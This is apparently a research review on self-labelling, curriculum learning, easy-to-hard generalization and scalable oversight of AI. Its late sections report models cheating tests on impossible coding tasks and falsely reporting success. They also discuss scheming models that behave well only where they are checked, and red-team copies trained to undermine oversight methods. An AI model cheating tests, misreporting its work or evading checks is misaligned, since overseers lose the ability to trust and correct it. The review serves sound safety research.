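A filter that catches half of all wrong labels holds the error at about 2%, because it soon removes as many wrong labels as each stage adds. If the filter cannot recognize inherited mistakes, errors keep building up at about half the original speed. A majority vote can have this problem, because models trained on the same wrong labels may agree on them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy on problems it had once labelled wrongly fell with each round of training.

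A model may not copy every mistake it is trained on. When Lee and colleagues added wrong labels to the data, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and then collapsed. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits, are probably easier to learn than random numbers, which would explain why they did more damage.

Errors can also grow faster than in the example. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses a model that adapts to gradually changing data by training on its own labels. If the starting error is $\alpha_0$, the error after $T$ stages is at most $e^{cT}\alpha_0$ for some constant $c$, and the paper gives a case in which the error grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. If each stage multiplied the error by 1.5, an error of 2% at stage 1 would reach 77% at stage 10. Skipping the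 intermediate stages can be worse, reducing accuracy to 0%.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much smaller upper limit on the error. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the limit is the starting error plus $T\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the change between stages. Splitting the same overall change into twice as many stages halves $\Delta$ and leaves $T\Delta$ the same. The two results must rest on different assumptions, since error that actually grew exponentially would exceed the smaller limit. Neither result gives developers a number to plan with, because $c$ and $\Delta$ are hard to measure on real tasks.

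### Majority votes on competition mathematics

Several groups have tried self-labelling on competition problems, whose difficulty can't be counted in digits or moves. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,000 labelled problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a 10-point scale and 18,000 unlabelled ones rated 5.0 to 10.0. They trained the model on the labelled problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. The model then answered each unlabelled problem twice. If the two answers matched, that answer became the label. Otherwise, the model reconsidered the less uncertain cases and left the rest for a later round.

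After three rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.6% over five maths tests, compared with 43.3% after training on the easy labels alone and 49.5% after training with all 20,000 labels. The unlabelled problems therefore added a substantial 7 points, but the 1.1-point lead over full supervision is minor, because one test has only 30 problems and each moves the average by two-thirds of a point. The gain was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 23.6% with easy labels to 24.9%.

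Yu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, for two Qwen models, and measured average accuracy over six tests. Training without labels instead of with the filtered labels lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and skipping the initial training on easy labels lowered it by 2.8. Using one round instead of three lowered it by 1.9, so the gradual progression from easier to harder problems mattered least.

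Training on the majority answer fails when the most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. A model may usually be right but happen to produce a wrong majority in a small sample, which more samples can fix. Or its most likely answer may be wrong, and then more samples make the mistake more certain. For a question with two possible answers, they show that a vote over $m$ samples differs from the model's most likely answer with probability at most

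$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that one sample is right. With 201 samples and $\rho = 0.6$, the vote is wrong at most 1.8% of the time. With $\rho = 0.4$, it is wrong at least 98.2% of the time. Both models look equally confident, so nobody can tell them apart without outside information. Their own method addresses only the sampling problem.

Hard questions make both problems worse. GRPO can amplify a label that few answers support, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If a fraction $f$ of the answers match the label, each matching answer gets a training weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This weight is 1 when half of the answers match and 3 when only a tenth do, so the least reliable labels have the strongest effect per answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses this by giving no reward unless the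 leading answer is well ahead of the others.

*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) changes how the votes are counted by also considering how similar the solutions' reasoning is and how confident the model was in each. Across seven models and five benchmarks, this improved on the untrained model by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for a plain vote. Its advantage over the plain vote reached 7.5 points where the answers were more divided. The method can select a correct answer that only a minority of solutions reached, but all the information still comes from the same model.

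In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Their method brings in outside evidence by having a language model turn each solution into a short Python program and giving extra votes to solutions that match the program's output. These results are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, trained on the test questions without their answers.

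| MATH level | Before training | Plain vote | Vote with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The code checks helped more on harder problems, though their 2-point gain at level 5 amounts to fewer than three of the 134 problems. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, they raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8%. Much of the far larger gain from plain voting probably came from elicitation. Before training, the model did worse at level 1 than at level 3, which suggests that it often failed for reasons other than difficulty, such as the format of its answers. Earlier tests also showed that a larger model from the same family had memorized many MATH-500 problems. For Llama 3.2 3B, from a different developer, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 61.6% with plain voting and to 63.3% with code checks.

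### Tasks that allow filtering

A filter needs a sign of error that can be detected without the correct answer. The methods above use four such signs, each of which works on a different range of tasks.

| Sign of error | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A program rejects the answer | Mazes, formal proofs, code with good tests, calculations | Results that no program can judge |
| The answer has the wrong form | Arithmetic, where harder problems have longer answers | Wrong answers that look normal |
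| Copies of the model disagree | Tasks with one right answer and scattered mistakes | Mistakes that the copies share |
| An easy-trained evaluator gives a low score | Solutions with steps that resemble easy ones | Steps of a kind that easy problems lack |

A reliable program check is hard supervision, so a developer who has one usually doesn't need self-labelling. Liao and colleagues' code checks fall between the two, since the computer's arithmetic is reliable but a language model decides what to compute. If the code is based on the same misreading of the problem as the solution, the check will confirm a wrong answer.

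Voting only works when a program can compare the answers. Two good essays or research plans can differ, so a difference between them does not mean that either has an error. Yu and colleagues say their method does not yet apply to creative writing or scientific research.

For such tasks, an easy-trained evaluator is often the only one of the four that remains, and its accuracy on hard problems also depends on easy-to-hard generalization. Sun and colleagues could measure that accuracy because MATH includes answers to its hard problems. Their combined evaluator correctly classified 74.4% of solutions in a set that was half right and half wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer without hard answers could measure the evaluator only at the levels people can label, and would have to estimate how quickly its accuracy falls above them.

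## Judging claims about scalable oversight that cite one regime for the other

Curriculum research has produced decades of results, many of them positive, while easy-only experiments are recent and have conflicting results. Anyone arguing that AI systems will learn tasks people cannot check therefore has a reason to cite the larger curriculum literature, and the substitution is hard to notice because both regimes are called "easy to hard". The confusion tends to come from definitions and citations, so it can appear even in papers whose experiments are sound.

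### Definitions and citations that blur the line

The 2009 definition of a curriculum requires training to end on the full target distribution. Wang and colleagues' 2020 survey repeats that definition and adds two looser ones. The first, data-level generalized curriculum learning, drops all three original conditions and allows any sequence of reweightings of the target distribution. The second allows any sequence of training criteria, including changes to the loss function or model size.

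The truncated schedule on MATH levels 1 to 3 and a schedule that runs from level 5 down to level 1 both fail the 2009 definition of a curriculum but meet the data-level one. Under the data-level definition, a finding that "curricula improve performance" therefore doesn't establish whether the model ever trained on correct answers to hard problems.

Wang and colleagues had practical reasons for relaxing the conditions. Curricula in reinforcement learning often train an agent on one task at a time, and some schedules move from easier subsets to harder ones without going back. Neither kind trains on the whole dataset at once, though both reach the hard tasks. But the survey also lists domain adaptation, where the target data have no labels, among the uses of curricula. The term "curriculum" therefore covers set-ups both with and without hard supervision.

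Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use "curriculum" still more broadly in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction without any correct answers or human labels. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half of the reward and the older ones share the other half, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Human judges preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time.

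The judge's checklist progresses in this curriculum, but the stories need not get any harder. Motwani and colleagues wanted the checklist to change during training because a fixed one invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. When they trained with a fixed checklist and absolute scores, the reward climbed steadily but the model's win rate against the original soon levelled off. Their result is relevant to training without labels, but it doesn't support easy-to-hard ordering, and the classical curriculum results don't support their result.

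Sun and colleagues carefully separate their setting from methods that help people check AI outputs and from weak-to-strong generalization. Yet their review of earlier work on easy-to-hard generalization ends with a theoretical result on iterative machine teaching, cited as showing that "training classifiers from easy to hard examples yield better generalization". In iterative machine teaching, a teacher picks the examples that a learner sees at each step, and in the original version the teacher already knows the solution. The result is about the order in which the learner sees examples. Nothing in Sun and colleagues' experiments depends on it, but a reader who relied on that paragraph would wrongly think that easy-only training had a theoretical justification.

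Hase and colleagues distinguish the two regimes more clearly than most. They write that curriculum learning tries to order the training data optimally, whereas they ask how the hardness of the training data affects performance on hard tests. They later report that their results "contrast notably with past work in curriculum learning and compositional generalization", and suggest that modern language models do better because they learned so much in pretraining.

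That contrast is fair for compositional generalization, where studies test models on combinations missing from the training data and so measure something close to what Hase and colleagues measured. It is weaker for curriculum learning, because Bengio and colleagues, whom Hase and colleagues cite, mainly measured the effect of the order of training examples. Hase and colleagues also describe curriculum learning as historically concerned with performance on hard data points, but the classical studies rarely scored those points separately.

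### What each approach to oversight does about the missing labels

The distinction matters because the two main approaches to scalable oversight, improving people's judgement and relying on generalization, treat hard labels differently. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the first as an attempt to strengthen the supervisor until training becomes an ordinary machine-learning problem again. (He uses "scalable oversight" for this approach only, as many researchers now do, while Hase and colleagues use it for the whole problem.)

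Some scalable oversight methods, including debate, AI assistance and task decomposition, try to extend reliable labels to harder problems. Suppose people can reliably label maths problems up to level 3. If two AI systems debate a proposed answer to a level 5 problem, and a human judge can tell from the debate which side is right, the developer has a level 5 label. With enough such labels, the developer can build the final stage of an easy-to-hard curriculum, and research on curricula becomes relevant to which problems to present first. That research doesn't show whether the debates produced correct labels, which is the harder question.

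Developers rely on generalization when labels for hard problems are missing or poor, so a gain from a curriculum that needs good labels for those problems doesn't help them.

The labels that oversight produces may also be worse than this account suggests. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider the especially difficult task of estimating, from a body of research, whether a new AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They point out that splitting this task into parts leaves some that still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about those parts too.

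Combining the parts is also a problem because their errors are correlated. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way of handling this. Overseeing such a task may produce noisy hard labels, in the terms used for the six training regimes, with errors that are all in the same direction.

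Developers will probably mix the approaches. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike lists eight combinations, which differ in what supervision the hard tasks receive and therefore in which experiments are relevant. Four of them follow.

| Combination | Supervision on hard tasks | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People label data with AI help, and a reward model generalizes from their labels | Assisted labels as far as people can follow, then reward-model scores | Accuracy of the assisted labels, and of the reward model beyond them |
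| People judge some debates, and a model generalizes to new debates | Human verdicts on some, model verdicts on the rest | Accuracy of the verdicts, and transfer to debates that people have not judged |
| Oversight where it works, generalization elsewhere | Labels on some tasks, none on others | Easy-only experiments, for the tasks without labels |
| Oversight for training, generalization as an independent check | Labels from oversight throughout | Curriculum experiments for the order, easy-only ones for the check |

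Leike also made a rough estimate of how far these methods could go. His target was models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Simple weak-to-strong generalization might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another factor of 10 to 100, which leaves a factor of 10 to 100 for oversight. He calls the figures an educated guess. He also says his team had not studied how well a reward model trained by generalization holds up when another model optimizes against it, although these combinations depend on this.

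### Will training on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

AI companies now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and they keep adding new kinds of task. Some people in the field expect the resulting skills to carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and was the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced scalable oversight. He made the strongest version of this claim in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

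Amodei argues that reinforcement learning is following the same path as pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned mostly from fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things it had never seen in exactly that form, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with what amounted to a crude linear regression. In his view, reinforcement learning is broadening in a similar way, from maths competitions to code to many other tasks, and developers add training tasks to increase breadth, without needing to cover every skill.

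Patel objected that so much emphasis on verification suggests a lack of faith in generalization, since people get better at things with and without a checkable reward. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He was slightly less sure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. In the bad case, he said, models would master everything checkable and many of those skills would generalize, but some uncheckable tasks would stay out of reach.

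The plan he describes widens the range of tasks over time, as a curriculum does, but it cannot include the last stage because tasks that nobody can check supply no reward. Rising scores on each new batch of checkable tasks therefore don't show that the plan works on uncheckable ones. The pretraining analogy has a similar weakness. Text supplies its own labels, so GPT-2's developers could add the kinds of text that GPT-1 had lacked, but nobody can add rewards for uncheckable tasks in the same way. The linear regression example is better support, since it involves a skill that the model was not directly trained on.

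Amodei's claim also differs from the one that most easy-only experiments test, because it concerns generalization from checkable to uncheckable tasks rather than from easy to hard ones. Checkable tasks can be extremely hard, as olympiad problems are, and uncheckable ones can be fairly easy. Radhakrishnan thinks cryptography may be as difficult as AI safety research but has better ways of telling good work from bad. He calls generalizing from cryptography to AI safety research domain generalization, and expects it to be easier than generalizing from easy tasks to difficult ones, at least between similar fields. A result from training on MATH levels 1 to 3 and testing on levels 4 to 5 is therefore at best indirect evidence about Amodei's claim.

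#### A controlled test with chat as the uncheckable task

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more direct test. They trained the base version of Qwen3-4B several times, keeping the reinforcement-learning method and the number of prompts fixed while varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They tested every model on mathematics, code and open-ended conversation. The table's last two columns are win rates on two conversation benchmarks, judged by another language model.

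| Training | Prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answers checked | 5,000 | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answers checked | 5,000 | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, answers checked (General-Reasoner-4B) | 230,000 | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 5,000 | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

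Training on checked maths answers made the model much better at conversation, so Amodei is right that this kind of transfer happens, but it was far from complete. A calculation like the one for SGR, with the chat-trained model in place of the hard-trained comparator, gives the maths-trained model 45% on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Widening the questions from maths to many subjects raised these figures only to 54% and 74%. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts from the same broad pool, reached 46% and 73%.

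The small difference between the second and third rows is the result that matters most for a claim about widening. It comes from a small model and a short training run, and a frontier laboratory's tasks are far more varied than a set of mostly scientific questions. Some of the transfer may also be elicitation, because the untrained model had not yet learned to behave like an assistant and almost any reinforcement learning might have helped with that.

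Yin and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping the questions the same. On the multi-subject questions, replacing the answer check with a reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1% to 47.8% and barely changed the maths scores. An answer check doesn't reward the qualities that make a reply helpful. Motwani and colleagues report a related pattern across the field, in which the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as laboratories scaled up training on the checkable ones. The gap could widen even with substantial transfer, but not with complete transfer.

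#### The objections from the AI Security Institute

A program cannot mark chat replies, but people can say which of two they prefer, and the reward model in Yin and colleagues' experiment had learned from such preferences. Bowkis and colleagues base their main objection on a distinction between two kinds of fuzzy task, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, including writing. Others are also hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Their examples of the second kind come from the history of science and include the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

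They accept that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, but they dispute the cause. Developers have trained models directly on writing and similar tasks, with human feedback or the model's own critiques, which is a simpler explanation than transfer from mathematics. If this explanation is right, the supposedly unsupervised tasks were supervised by other means. Models should also fail in the cases that matter most, because human feedback is unreliable on hard-to-supervise tasks.

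Bowkis and colleagues next consider the more targeted plan of training on a checkable task that closely resembles the real one. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it could then design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They argue that such training can be no better than the honesty tests behind it. No one could measure the transfer directly without a way to judge the new experiment, and a developer who had one could use it for training.

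In most fields, mistakes eventually come to light because somebody acts on them and sees the result. Alignment research may not be able to rely on this safely. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an overoptimistic safety assessment that leads to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, contrasts alignment with ordinary AI research, where it is usually safe to try something and see what happens.

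#### Replies and a possible exchange rate

One reply is that fewer tasks are uncheckable than it seems. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong commentary that mostly sides with Amodei, argues that many uncheckable tasks consist of checkable parts, and that skills often work outside the range of training, though less well. This helps with a task like building a large piece of software, but less with a safety assessment, where the difficulty lies in weighing the parts against each other.

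Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper, doesn't treat the barrier as absolute either. In an online comment, he guesses that, for neighbouring tasks, training on checkable problems takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as training on the target task. His example is using olympiad problems to improve at judging which of two proofs is clearer. If a fixed ratio like this held widely, developers could make up for missing labels with more computation.

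Yin and colleagues' results are evidence against a fixed rate for tasks that are further apart. General-Reasoner-4B was trained on 46 times as many prompts as the chat-trained model but had about half its win rate on AlpacaEval. Pfau himself expects diminishing returns, so the rate would rise with more training, and he thinks some uncheckable tasks may need their own training. His guess may still hold in the cases he had in mind, because two judgements about proofs are much closer to each other than conversation is to science questions.

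Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One uses tasks that only experts can judge, with their verdicts as the answer key. Another uses research questions that scientists settled after a model's training data ended. Both are easy-only designs with hidden answers. They would show whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement on questions that were open when the model was trained, which is closer to the disputed claim than any test on chat.

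### A model that can answer and a model that will

All the results so far concern ability. A developer who gives a model work that nobody can check also needs the model to use its ability as intended, and test accuracy is weak evidence that it will.

One model could give its best estimate of the true answer, while another gives the answer it predicts human graders will mark as correct. On problems that people can label reliably, their answers are identical, so training on levels 1 to 3 cannot favour one over the other. A test on levels 4 and 5 cannot separate them either, as long as graders would recognize the right answers. But if graders are wrong about 40% of the questions in some specialized field, and both models do their own task perfectly, the graders would give the second model full marks and the first one 60%.

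Hase and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning on easy questions may encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which should work the same way at every level of difficulty. Their experiments cannot test this against the alternative because, as they acknowledge, they could use only datasets that people had labelled reliably. Their conclusion that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought" is best read as a claim about ability.

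There is already evidence that a model can be heavily trained in a checkable domain and still behave dishonestly in it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models released in spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Coding is among the most heavily trained checkable domains, so lack of practice does not explain this behaviour. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but they are useful for measurement because the only good response is to admit failure, and a researcher can count how often a model does so.

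A deliberately deceptive model would be harder to detect. Radhakrishnan notes that a scheming model could probably tell the checkable domains from the ones its developers care about, then behave well in the first and misbehave in the second. Leike sees the same danger in relying on generalization, because a model more capable than people should recognize when they can no longer check its work. He calls this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He therefore prefers to use weak-to-strong generalization as one of several consistency checks, along with questioning the model in different ways and examining its internal workings, since each additional check makes a consistent lie harder to maintain.

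Radhakrishnan proposes separate tests for models that are not scheming and models that might be. For the first, researchers withhold the correct answers in some domain and see how well a method does without them, as in an easy-only experiment. For the second, one team trains copies of the model to undermine the method, and another team has to show that the method still works. He admits it is unclear how anyone could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong methods under the second test.

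Widening the training set might improve intent as well as ability. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, another online essay, suggests including decisions about whether to evade human control, or how to use power if given the chance, so that good judgement generalizes as skills do. It warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A wider set of maths and coding tasks contains few such decisions, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of how a model would decide in these situations.

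### Five questions for one claim

Amodei's claim that models already generalize substantially from checkable to uncheckable tasks is a good test case because it is specific, recent and influential.

1. What supervision did the hard tasks receive? Amodei mentions subjective rewards, including those based on human feedback, as part of the same training recipe. Commercial models have therefore probably had direct supervision on many uncheckable tasks, and their skill at those tasks cannot count as transfer.
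2. What are the baseline and the comparator? He gives neither in the interview. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, which has both, training on checked answers achieved between 45% and 74% of the gain from training on chat directly.
3. Who could judge the test? Somebody must have judged the uncheckable tasks to see that the models had improved. The observation can therefore cover only tasks that people are able to assess, such as writing, and a safety assessment that experts get systematically wrong falls outside it.
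4. Does the gap in the evidence match the gap in the claim? Chat differs from mathematics in subject and in how a program can mark it, but an ordinary reply is not hard to judge. Evidence for a mission to Mars would need test tasks that are both difficult and slow to reveal mistakes.
5. Is the claim about ability or intent? It is about ability. The LessWrong commentary observes that the interview contained essentially no discussion of alignment, so nobody should cite the statement as evidence that a model will be honest where its work goes unchecked.
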